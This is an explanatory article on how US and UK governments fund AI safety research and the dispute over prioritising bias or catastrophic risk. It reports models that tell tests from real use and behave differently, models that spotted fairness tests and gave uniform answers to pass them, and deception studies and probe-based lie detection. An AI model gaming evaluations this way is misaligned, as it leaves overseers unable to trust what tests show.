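# Government funding of AI safety research and the dispute over bias and catastrophic risk

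## What the dispute is about and how research priorities are set

AI safety research is the study of how artificial intelligence (AI) systems fail or do damage, and how to prevent it. Governments fund some of this work, which includes very different kinds of projects. In one, researchers check whether a model that screens job applications disadvantages women. They give it pairs of résumés that differ only in the applicant's first name and count how often each version passes. In another, researchers check whether they can keep a model from deceiving the people who operate it. They give it a task in which lying would help it succeed, see whether it lies, retrain it, and test it again in new situations. People in the field have called both kinds of work AI safety research. Researchers in both areas seek public money, and officials and scientists disagree about which should come first.

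Part of the disagreement comes from the kind of evidence each study yields. Suppose the screening model shortlists 30 of every 100 men and 20 of every 100 women with identical résumés. The ratio is two-thirds, below the four-fifths that US employment regulators adopted in 1978 as a rule of thumb for spotting discrimination. If an employer already uses the model, women are already losing interviews. Deception studies rarely give such clear results. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organizations, found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a model that behaves well in a test may behave differently in use. The worst outcomes that deception researchers consider also involve systems more capable than the ones they can test today.

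### Kinds of risk

Present harms are those AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, wrongful decisions, surveillance and fraud. Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to do harm, for example to carry out a cyberattack or develop a weapon. Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes mass death or an irreversible loss of human control, either through misuse or through the system's own behavior.

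Misuse overlaps with the other two categories. A swindler who clones a voice to empty a pensioner's bank account is misusing AI and doing a present harm. Someone who used a model to build a pathogen would also be misusing it, but on a catastrophic scale. People who care mostly about either present harms or catastrophic risk can therefore count part of misuse as their concern.

Bengio and colleagues divide AI risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and they count both everyday unreliability and loss of control as malfunctions. Such classifications matter because they determine what an official assessment covers. The 2025 edition of their report dealt with bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. For the 2026 edition they narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. This excluded bias, though they did not argue that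 it matters less. They reasoned that careful analysis is most valuable where uncertainty is high, and that other bodies, including a United Nations scientific panel, examine the broader concerns.

"Bias" has two meanings in this dispute. In research on discrimination, it means systematically worse results for people of a given race, sex, age or other group. In US federal policy since 2025, it usually means ideological bias, a political slant in an AI system's answers. President Donald Trump called for AI systems free of ideological bias in Executive Order 14179, published that January (Federal Register, 2025). An official can therefore promise to fight ideological bias while ending work on discriminatory bias, without contradiction.

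Some research, such as interpretability, doesn't belong to any single kind of risk. Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a model as it computes an answer, and one of its common tools is the probe. To build one, researchers run a model on a few thousand inputs, half with some property and half without it, and record the activations for each input, a long list of numbers h that the model computes partway through. They then fit a simple classifier, a weighted sum w·h + b, that separates the two halves, and test it on new inputs. If it still works, the activations contain information about the property. To find out whether the model uses that information, researchers remove the component of h along w and check whether the output changes.

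In a résumé screener, a probe for whether the applicant is a woman can reveal that the model infers sex from a netball club and marks the applicant down for it. A probe for whether a request concerns a nerve agent can be used to filter out misuse. A probe for whether a statement is false and the model has the information to identify it as false can serve as a crude lie detector.

The mathematics is the same each time, but some labels are harder to get than others. Résumés are easy to sort by the applicant's sex, but a researcher who wants a few thousand examples of a model deceiving someone first has to establish that the model was deceiving and not just mistaken. An interpretability grant can therefore serve all three agendas, though probably not equally, and the choice of test cases strongly affects which one benefits most.

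### The agencies and their names

Five public bodies come up repeatedly. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the measurement and standards agency within the US Commerce Department. The current version of NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017) page describes the agency's AI work as research, testing, guidelines and standards, and help putting them into practice. NIST is not a regulator. Its best-known product in this field is the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organizations. CAISI, a center inside NIST, tests AI models.

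The National Science Foundation (NSF) is the main US funder of university computer science. Its *Super Intelligence* overview puts NSF spending on AI at over $700 million a year. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, hires program managers for a few years at a time and lets each build a program around one technical problem. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a government body that tests advanced models and funds outside research. It also shares the secretariat of the *International AI Safety Report* with Mila, a research institute in Montreal.

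CAISI has had three names in three years. The Biden administration announced it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In May 2025, after the change of president, officials were considering a new name that kept the word "safety", according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). The next month Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation instead. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. Slides that NIST's acting director prepared for its advisory committee confirmed that the center would stay within the agency (Burkhardt, *NIST Announcements*, 2025). In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or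 CAISSI.

The center's tasks have changed much less than its name since Lutnick took it over. His June 2025 list of tasks and the one in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* match almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". Both direct the center toward "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Neither list includes discrimination or loss of control. The closest task to loss of control is looking for covert, malicious behavior in foreign adversaries' AI systems.

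In practice, the staff work on a slightly wider range of topics than that. They have written about models that cheat on evaluations, and NIST lists a joint exercise with UK AISI among the center's news. The center still focuses mainly on misuse and security. The draft guide in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), open for comment until February 2027, concerns uplift, meaning how much a model adds to what a person could do without it.

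The "Super Intelligence" in the new name comes from Executive Order 14434, which Trump signed on September 29, 2026. The order directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI, in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt, and that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had 60 days to draft a new legal definition for Congress. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that, until Congress acts, SI keeps the US Code's existing definition of AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives.

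Federal documents and the safety literature use "superintelligence" differently, which can mislead anyone who reads both. In the safety literature, it means a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field. In federal usage, even a résumé screener counts as Super Intelligence. Agencies have also been inconsistent in switching from "AI" to "Super Intelligence". Giella found both terms on the same State Department page, and half of the 12 projects in an Energy Department announcement of Super Intelligence awards still had "AI" in their titles. On NSF's page, the link "Find funding in SI" runs a search for "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, has said that Congress will not adopt the term for AI in general. If he is right, statutes will keep using "AI" while the agencies that carry them out use "Super Intelligence".

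### How an American research agenda changes

There are at least eight ways to shift government funding from hiring studies to deception studies, or the reverse. They differ greatly in who can use them and how long they take.

The quickest public way to set research priorities is an executive order, which needs no vote and can take effect the day the president signs it. It cannot provide money, it binds agencies only as far as existing law allows, and the next president can revoke it just as quickly. Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), took up 36 pages of the Federal Register. Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. His own order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), took up three pages.

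Federal research funding starts with the White House budget request. The request starts with an annual memo telling agencies which fields of research to favor, issued by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which assembles the president's budget, and the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which Kratsios directs. The memo usually appears in August, as agencies draft their proposals, according to *White House Issues FY27 Science and Technology Priorities* (2025), a note from FABBS, a federation of behavioral and brain science associations. *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Administration Research and Development Budget Priorities* (Vought and Kratsios, 2025) came late, on September 23. *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation* (Kratsios and Vought, 2026), the memo for fiscal year 2028, which begins in October 2027, came early, on July 21.

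So more than fourteen months pass between the memo and the first spending under the budget it shapes. Boston University's *Federal Government Releases Fiscal Year 2027 Research Priorities* (2025) treats the memo as a forecast of the next budget request, which seems about right. The request is only a proposal. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers' *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts* recounts that Trump asked for large cuts to science agencies for fiscal 2026, Congress largely preserved their core research funding in January 2026, and Trump then asked for cuts again.

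Congress acts through two kinds of law. The first, an authorization, creates a program, gives an agency a duty and may set a ceiling on spending. It takes years to pass, and it lasts. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 became law on January 1, 2021, as part of a much larger defense bill. The notes to the US Code on CounselStack, a legal database, show that the act added a new chapter on AI and a new section on NIST's duties, and amended the law governing NSF. The AI Risk Management Framework originated in the NIST section, which lists safety, fairness and bias among the properties for which NIST should establish common definitions. A president can tell NIST to revise the framework, but removing those words from the statute would take another act of Congress.

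Appropriations provide the actual money, one year at a time. One annual bill funds NIST, NSF and OSTP, while the defense bill funds DARPA. When Congress misses the October deadline, agencies usually operate at last year's funding level under a stopgap law and cannot start new programs, which in effect keeps the old priorities in place for a few months.

The committee sets out its expectations in an explanatory statement that accompanies the bill. Such statements mostly lack the force of law, but agencies follow them because the same committee writes the next year's bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* names AI, quantum information science, and weather and climate research as fields to support, and directs inspectors general to review how Commerce and NSF spend their grants.

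A congressional committee can specify funding down to the sum for a single center, or it can leave the choice to the agency. Congress normally leaves the choice to OSTP by giving it a single account that isn't divided by activity, as the House Science Committee (2026) explained in a paper for a July 2026 hearing. Broader accounts leave more of the decisions to lower-level officials.

Those officials write solicitations, the published calls for proposals that define what research is eligible. In 2019 NSF opened a program on fairness in AI, where the hiring study would have fitted. In 2023 it opened one on "safe learning-enabled systems", where the deception study would have had a better chance. Either project would have needed substantial rewriting to suit the other call. An agency can therefore change the national research agenda by ceasing to issue one of these calls, even if it rejects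 no proposals.

Merit review comes next and normally takes about six months. Outside scientists rate the proposals, and program officers recommend which to fund. At NSF, the reviewers rate intellectual merit and broader impacts on society. Reviewers can favor one kind of risk over another only among proposals eligible under the solicitation, but they have traditionally had the most influence over the choice among those.

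Trump has weakened peer review. In August 2025 he ordered political appointees to examine new funding calls and grants, and made reviewers' recommendations advisory. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) went further in July 2026. *OSTP Director Releases Landmark Report and Recommendations for Renewing American Scientific Discovery* (2026) includes a recommendation to diversify funding beyond "slow consensus peer review". A defender of that idea would point out that consensus panels tend to judge unfamiliar work harshly, and that deception research was unfamiliar not long ago. But whoever replaces the panel has more freedom to choose projects by topic.

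Besides grants, agencies can steer research through partnership agreements, in which a company, nonprofit or other agency agrees to share models, data or staff time. CAISI works largely through these agreements, which agency leaders can sign in weeks or months without a vote or a review panel. It has a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit, and a memorandum with the General Services Administration to evaluate AI systems when the government buys them. The terms can redirect the partners' work as well as the agency's, as when NIST rewrote its agreement with outside researchers in 2025. The National (2026) reported that NIST also renamed those researchers' group in May 2026, from the AI Safety Consortium to the Artificial Intelligence Consortium. The renamed group's goals include innovation and adoption, and it has six task groups on measurement and evaluation.

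The last lever is terminating a grant that has already been awarded. An agency can do this by letter, as NSF did to well over a thousand grants in 2025, and the money stops within days unless a court intervenes. The other levers mostly shape research that has not started, whereas termination can leave experiments unfinished and doctoral students without salaries.

Who runs the office also matters. In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited the news site The Information. They would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, whom Lutnick had invited six months earlier to help manage the center.

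That same month Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* lists its leaders as the director of national intelligence, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's research chief and the head of the federal personnel office. None of the four is from NSF or NIST. It is unclear how involved the group will be in research funding.

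The president and the people the president appoints control most of the fast ways to change research priorities, and Congress controls the slow ones. Total funding can stay nearly flat for years while the work it pays for changes within months.

### How a British research agenda changes

The British budget process has fewer stages than the American one. The Treasury sets departmental budgets for several years at once in a spending review. Parliament approves the totals but in practice does not change them, and it has no equivalent of the American explanatory statement. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology then divides the science budget under its secretary of state. The steps after that depend on how independent each body is from the minister.

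UK AISI is part of the department, so a minister can change its name or remit by announcement, as one did in February 2025. Ministers have less direct control over the research councils, which belong to UK Research and Innovation, the national funding agency. The most important council for computer science is the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council. Under the Haldane principle, a convention that Parliament wrote into law in 2017, ministers may set broad priorities but experts judge individual proposals. A minister who wants more deception research can give the councils money for a program on it, but then has to wait a year or so while they write the call and review the bids.

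The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British agency similar to DARPA, is the furthest from ministers' control. The 2022 act that created it lets the agency choose its own projects, although ministers provide its budget and can intervene on grounds of national security. One of its early programs, Safeguarded AI, sought mathematical guarantees about what an AI system will do. However, formal independence does not always protect a publicly funded body from political pressure. The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, is an independent charity that gets most of its core funding from the research council. In July 2025 the science secretary, Peter Kyle, wrote to its chair asking the institute to shift its focus toward defense, and mentioned that its funding could be reviewed.

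### Chronology

- **March 2019:** NSF and Amazon announce a joint grant program on fairness in AI.
- **January 1, 2021:** The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 becomes US law.
- **January 2023:** NIST publishes the AI Risk Management Framework.
- **October–November 2023:** Biden signs Executive Order 14110. Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and both countries announce AI safety institutes.
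- **January 2025:** Trump revokes Order 14110 and signs Order 14179.
- **February 2025:** Britain's AI Safety Institute becomes the AI Security Institute.
- **June 2025:** The US AI Safety Institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.
- **May 2026:** NIST's AI Safety Consortium becomes the Artificial Intelligence Consortium.
- **July 21, 2026:** OSTP and OMB issue research priorities for fiscal year 2028.
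- **September 29, 2026:** Trump signs Executive Order 14434 on the term "Super Intelligence".
- **October 2026:** Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force.
- **First week of December 2026:** Senator Bernie Sanders calls AI a national emergency and asks Congress to pause advanced AI.

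## The case for putting bias and other present harms first

People who hold this position want public research money to go to the damage AI systems are already doing before it goes to disasters that may never happen. Its best-known statements date from spring 2023, when Elon Musk and more than 2,000 others signed an open letter calling for a pause in the development of advanced AI. The letter cited a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, known as "Stochastic Parrots". The researchers who wrote the paper objected, including Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) after leaving Google, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* called the harms "real and present" and traced them to the people and companies that deploy automated systems. The researchers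 wanted regulators to work on transparency, accountability and exploitative labor practices. They agreed with parts of the letter, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes them as saying that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed those parts.

Others made similar arguments within weeks. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, wrote that a focus on imagined long-term risks does a disservice to people the technology is hurting today. They included data centers' water and energy use among the present harms. In June the editors of Nature told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Price and Connelly (2023) quote that line in *Nature and the Machines* to attack it. Also in June, Nuria Oliver, Bernhard Schölkopf and other European machine-learning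 researchers argued in The Conversation for attention to AI's tangible risks, a view they shared with ethicists and social scientists.

Two research institutes have pressed the case with governments. The AI Now Institute in New York focuses on the concentrated power of large technology companies. The Ada Lovelace Institute in London wants officials to define AI safety broadly enough to include harms people suffer now. This position is milder than Gebru and Bender's, since a government could accept it and still fund research on catastrophic risk.

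### The arguments

The simplest argument is that present harms are documented. Researchers have found discriminatory software and counted the people it affected, so funders know the problem exists, while the case for funding research on losing control of future systems relies on a forecast.

Present harms also often fall on people who are less able to protect themselves. A bank can pay for protection against AI-assisted fraud, and a defense ministry can defend itself, but a rejected job applicant usually doesn't know that software read the application, let alone have the means to test it. *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* (Oduro, 2025) argues that governments now direct research toward threats to the state, and so leave workers, women, children, people of color and LGBTQ+ people exposed. This argument bears most directly on public funding, since the people affected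 are unlikely to fund the research themselves.

A third argument is that research on present harms is better because its claims are easier to test. A researcher who claims to have fixed a biased résumé screener has to show that the gap between its results for men and women is closing, and other people can repeat the test. Research on hypothetical systems has a weaker check of this kind, or none.

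The last argument is that warnings of future catastrophe serve AI companies' interests, because they make the companies' products sound powerful and draw attention away from what those products do now. Nature's editors argued that portraying AI as an all-powerful machine encourages nations to race to develop it, which brings technology firms investment and weakens the case for regulating them.

This last argument is the weakest guide to funding. A warning can be convenient for a company and still be true, and the 2023 letter asked companies to stop some of their most valuable work. Price and Connelly advise decision makers to disregard attacks on the motives of people who give warnings, unless the attacks bear on credibility. US politics has also weakened the argument. Oduro recounts that Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" while promoting American AI at the Paris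 AI summit in February 2025. A government friendly to the industry had little use for talk of catastrophe. Whether such talk draws attention away from present harms is a separate question, which researchers have since tested in experiments.

### Two cases from before the language models

The standard American example is software that hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, 2019) examined the records and software scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital. The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year, and hospitals treated that prediction as a measure of how much help the patient needed.

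Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because they had less access to care. As a result, Black patients needed more care, on average, than white patients with the same predicted cost. At the score that triggered automatic enrollment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that closing this gap would have raised the Black share of automatically enrolled patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. When they worked with the algorithm's manufacturer to predict a mixture of health and cost, the excess illness among Black patients at a given score fell by 84%.

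This could happen without anyone being prejudiced. The software predicted costs accurately, so an auditor who checked only that would have passed it. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* uses the case to show how the choice of a proxy can build an existing inequality into a prediction.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal did far more damage, though it is harder to attribute to an algorithm. From 2013 the tax authority used a self-learning model to score benefit claims for the risk of error or fraud, and one input was whether the claimant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the official who checked a high-scoring claim received no explanation of the score. Over more than a decade the authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. It often demanded back the entire benefit over a small mistake,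 which drove families deep into debt. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and the data protection regulator later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its handling of nationality data.

The ruinous repayments came from the benefit rules and from officials who applied them harshly. The model sent foreign parents into that process more often, though it is unclear how many would have avoided it if the model had ignored nationality. This would probably not trouble Gebru and Bender, who blame the people who deploy the systems. It matters more to a research funder, because a better model would have solved only part of the problem.

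### Language models in medicine and care

Both of those systems predate the language models that hospitals and employers now use. In the largest medical test so far, Omar and colleagues gave nine language models 1,000 emergency department cases. They wrote each case in 32 versions, changing the patient's social or demographic description but not the clinical facts, and collected more than 1.7 million outputs. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarizes the results. The models recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQ+ groups six to seven times as often as for other patients, and recommended advanced imaging more often for patients with high incomes. All nine models showed these patterns, which clinical guidelines did not justify.

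Other results vary more from model to model. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) took social workers' descriptions of 617 older people from a London council's records and made a second version of each with the sex reversed. He had four models summarize both versions at several lengths, producing almost 30,000 summaries. Summaries by Meta's Llama 3 showed no measurable difference between men and women. Those by Google's Gemma emphasized men's physical and mental health problems and more often played down women's. Councils allocate care by need, so a summary that plays down a woman's problems could lead to her receiving fewer services, although Rickman measured the wording of the summaries and not the care that followed.

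A council that knew of these results could have chosen Llama 3 over Gemma, which is a decent argument for paying someone to run the test. The difference between the models also suggests caution about broad claims that "AI is biased". *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, counted 16 studies that looked for gender bias, 15 of which found it. But researchers tend to publish positive results, and some of those studies tested BERT, a Google model from 2018.

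### Language models in hiring

Hiring has attracted the most research, and the results are mixed. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) copied the design of a well-known field experiment on American employers. They gave 14 models pairs of applicants for real entry-level jobs, identical except for a distinctively Black or white name, and asked whether to offer a phone screen. Each model judged 24,024 pairs. The one model from 2023, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, favored white names by 2.12 percentage points, more than the 1.6 points that the field experiment found within employers. Across a million applications from Black candidates, a 2.12-point gap would mean about 21,000 fewer phone screens.

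Most of the 13 later models favored Black names, by up to 3 points, and the rest showed no clear gap. Similarly, GPT-3.5 favored men, while most later models favored women. Gao and colleagues regard a gap in either direction as unfair, and they think the shift probably happened because companies changed how they train models to behave.

Salary estimates showed a different pattern. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, most of them older, on male and female versions of 2,484 résumés, with each model playing two recruiter roles. In all ten combinations of model and role, the male version received a higher salary estimate, by 1% to 2.8%. Part of that gap came from wording the researchers had added on purpose, such as "empathetic" for women and "decisive" for men. When both versions had the same descriptions, the male name, title and pronouns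 still raised the estimate in three of four models in the ordinary recruiter role, but in only one of four in the senior role. An employer that audited only the shortlist could therefore conclude that its software favored women, and miss lower pay estimates for the women it shortlisted.

The newest models look better still, at least in simple tests. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of their 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. A candidate's place in the list mattered at least as much as any demographic signal, with the first candidate gaining about a tenth of a rank.

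Vohra and Ravikiran used short prompts and signaled race and sex only by name, so their study doesn't show that the problem is over. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had already found that short prompts can hide bias. Several leading models looked nearly fair until the researchers added details an employer's prompt might contain, such as a description of company culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The models then favored Black and female candidates, with gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates, even though every prompt told them not to discriminate. Their written reasoning showed no sign of this bias. When the résumé had no name, a mention of Morehouse College, where most students are Black, was enough to shift decisions. The models in that study are now more than a year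 old, and a realistic test of their successors would be more useful than another test that signals race and sex only by name.

These results weaken the claim that present harms are easy to measure. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models the same application under several names and later asked what the request was for, the models identified a fairness or bias test 89% of the time without prompting. In those cases they always ranked the candidates equal, so the test revealed nothing about their preferences. Deception researchers have much the same problem with models that can tell a test from real use. Bias researchers still have an advantage, because they can hide the comparison among applications of varying quality and because someone can check an employer's actual decisions. But a measurement from 2023 is of very little use for judging the models of 2026, so a funder would have to pay for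 the same tests repeatedly.

### What public funders paid for

Before 2025, American and British funders put a fair amount of money and staff time into this agenda. In March 2022, NIST published Special Publication 1270, on identifying and managing bias (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022). The guidance came from the agency's own research program and involved no grants. Special Publication 1270 traced bias to computation, as when a dataset underrepresents women, but also to people who misread data and to institutions whose normal operation disadvantages a group. Reva Schwartz, who led the work, said in NIST's announcement that organizations too often turn to "overly technical solutions". FedScoop called it the first document in which NIST consistently treated AI systems as socio-technical, meaning their effects depend on the people and institutions around them.

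The AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023 adopted the same three sources of bias. It lists "fair with harmful bias managed" among the characteristics of trustworthy AI and asks organizations to evaluate fairness and record the results. Because the framework is voluntary, it did more to give researchers a common vocabulary than to protect people, and in July 2025 the White House told NIST to revise it. Publication 1270 is still available. NIST's *AI Research* (2020) page on harmful bias, last updated in February 2025, calls the publication "a first step forward" but doesn't list any later steps.

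NIST began giving bias and other present harms less priority under Biden, more than a year before the change of president in 2025 sped up the shift. Oduro attended the November 2023 workshop that began the work of the US AI Safety Institute, and she asked for civil society's concerns, including discrimination, to be part of every working group. Instead, the one group on society and technology became a group on safety and security.

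NSF supported university research on fairness, first through a program with Amazon and then through a larger center, the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society (TRAILS). Led by the University of Maryland, TRAILS opened in May 2023 with $20 million from NSF and NIST. It funds research on how people come to trust AI systems and how they might take part in designing and governing them. NIST (2023) described the institute's aim as giving weight to ethics, human rights and communities "whose voices have been marginalized". By July 2025, TRAILS (2025) was describing its purpose in terms of innovation and competitiveness, though it still mentioned human rights.

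TRAILS has survived, and in March 2026 it announced 11 awards of up to $25,000 each for community projects, according to GW Engineering's *TRAILS Announces Broader Impact Awards to Empower Trustworthy AI Leaders* (2026). That summer it gave just over $515,000 to five research teams. The teams are studying how people regain trust after an AI failure, how people talk about trust, how local governments apply AI principles, how to teach responsible AI in public health, and how to make drones safer. The public health course covers fairness, but none of the five projects focuses mainly on discrimination. It is hard to tell from outside whether that reflects political caution or just the proposals TRAILS received.

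Britain's main program is Responsible AI UK (RAi UK), a research network led from the University of Southampton. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) gave it £31 million for five years, according to King's College London's *Responsible AI UK*. The network also makes grants, including much of the £12 million for work on problems in real-world use announced in UKRI's *£12 million for UK projects to address rapid AI advances*. Its larger projects examine AI in policing, the limits of language models in medicine, and ways for people without technical training to audit a system for harm. The auditing project addresses the argument about power fairly directly, since it gives the people affected a part in the testing.

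In November 2026 RAi UK was still running these projects and had events planned into 2027. New money has come in smaller amounts. In January 2026 the network divided close to £200,000 among 11 projects (RAi UK, 2026). It has also moved toward the government's priorities. Its annual report described work to reduce bias, but its plans for 2026 began with economic growth and adopting AI in the National Health Service, and included closer work with the police and the defense sector (RAi UK, 2025).

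A second British program, Bridging Responsible AI Divides (BRAID), brings arts and humanities researchers into the field, with the Ada Lovelace Institute and the BBC as partners. It has £15.9 million in planned funding through 2028, according to UKRI's *Responsible AI projects to boost creative and environment sectors*, and has awarded £3.5 million in grants to projects on live music, the arts and environmental governance. Responsible and trustworthy AI is also one of six priorities in UKRI's £1.6 billion AI strategy for 2026 to 2030, according to SMEweb's *UK Research and Innovation outlines strategy for £1.6 billion*. The British programs have kept their funding, but "responsible AI" now covers much besides discrimination and wrongful decisions.

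### Objections and replies

One complaint from engineers is that demands for "justice" or "inclusivity" may be right but give a programmer nothing specific to change. Roytburg and Miller (2025) call this the scoping argument in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. It matters in practice to a funding agency because a solicitation has to describe work that someone can finish.

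Karvonen and Marks offer a good reply, because they treated bias as an engineering problem and largely solved their version of it. They ran a model on texts about people of two groups, averaged the activations for each group, and used the difference to find a unit vector u that tracks race or sex. When the model later read a résumé, they replaced each activation v with v + (b − v·u)u, where b is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along u. This puts every applicant at the same neutral point along u and leaves the rest of v unchanged. Gaps of up to 12 points between groups usually fell below 1 point and always stayed below 2.5. Scores on a general knowledge test dropped by less than half a point for two of the models and by 1 to 3.7 points for the Gemma-3 models.

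This answers only part of the complaint. Editing activations could not have repaired the Dutch benefits system. Schwartz and colleagues argued that purely technical efforts against bias will fall short. This is awkward for advocates, because the more they insist that institutions cause the harm, the less their research looks like computer science. Some of it probably belongs with other funders, or with panels that include lawyers and social scientists, as TRAILS and RAi UK do.

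Another objection is that the law already deals with much of this. Federal statutes forbid employers to discriminate by race, sex or age, whether a person or software sorts the applications. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, whose screening software nearly every Fortune 500 company uses, must face class-action claims that it discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. Gao and colleagues call it the first case to challenge algorithmic hiring so broadly, and the plaintiffs needed no new AI law to bring it.

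Critics are right that the legal duty exists, but that is, if anything, a reason to fund measurements of bias, because a duty is of little use to someone who can't show a breach. The first Workday plaintiff sued in February 2023, and more than three years later the court still had not decided whether the software discriminated. A rejected applicant sees only their own rejection, and finding a pattern requires comparing thousands of applicants, which is what bias researchers do. Enforcement also depends on the government of the day. In April 2025 Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal outcomes without proof of intent, the kind that statistical evidence supports best.

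The hardest objection is that the harms people can measure may not be the largest ones. Huw Price, a philosopher, and Matthew Connelly, a historian who directed Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, made this objection in their reply to Nature. They borrow a rule from ordinary safety work that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone may ignore it. Emergency rooms test many healthy people with mild chest pain to avoid sending home the few who are having a heart attack. Price and Connelly also cite the space shuttle Challenger, whose managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure when their own engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. They argued that Nature's editors could not rule out a threat to humanity from AI, though they did not claim to know that there is one. They added that people can worry about two things at once.

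Defenders of the present-harms position can accept the rule and dispute its use. The rule requires an estimate of probability, and systems that nobody has built have no record of launches from which to make one. Without such an estimate, a large enough imagined disaster could justify spending the entire research budget on preventing it. This is a fair reply to anyone who wants to spend everything on catastrophic risk, but a much weaker one to Price and Connelly, who asked only that Nature not dismiss the risk.

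Present harms can also be hard to measure. The Dutch tax authority ruined families for years before anyone had a reliable count of them, and their lack of power made them easy both to accuse and to overlook. A funder who waits for good numbers will tend to miss such people, so prioritizing measurable harms can lead to different projects than prioritizing harms to the powerless. The résumé studies are cheap and repeatable, and researchers have done dozens of them. Some of the worst harm may be in benefit offices, police forces and care homes, which are harder for researchers to get into.

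## The case for putting catastrophic risk first

Some of the researchers who made modern AI possible think it could kill much of humanity or permanently escape human control, and they want governments to pay for prevention now. They include Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on neural networks, and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook. Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about the danger. In May of that year, he and Bengio signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed the statement, which *Affirmative safety* (2024) reprints.

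Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) set out the position at more length in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which the journal Science published in May 2024. Their co-authors included Russell, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. They wanted much more spending on the largest risks, well before those risks appear. They also named discrimination as a harm already evident, and wrote that dealing with present and future risks is "not a question of either/or".

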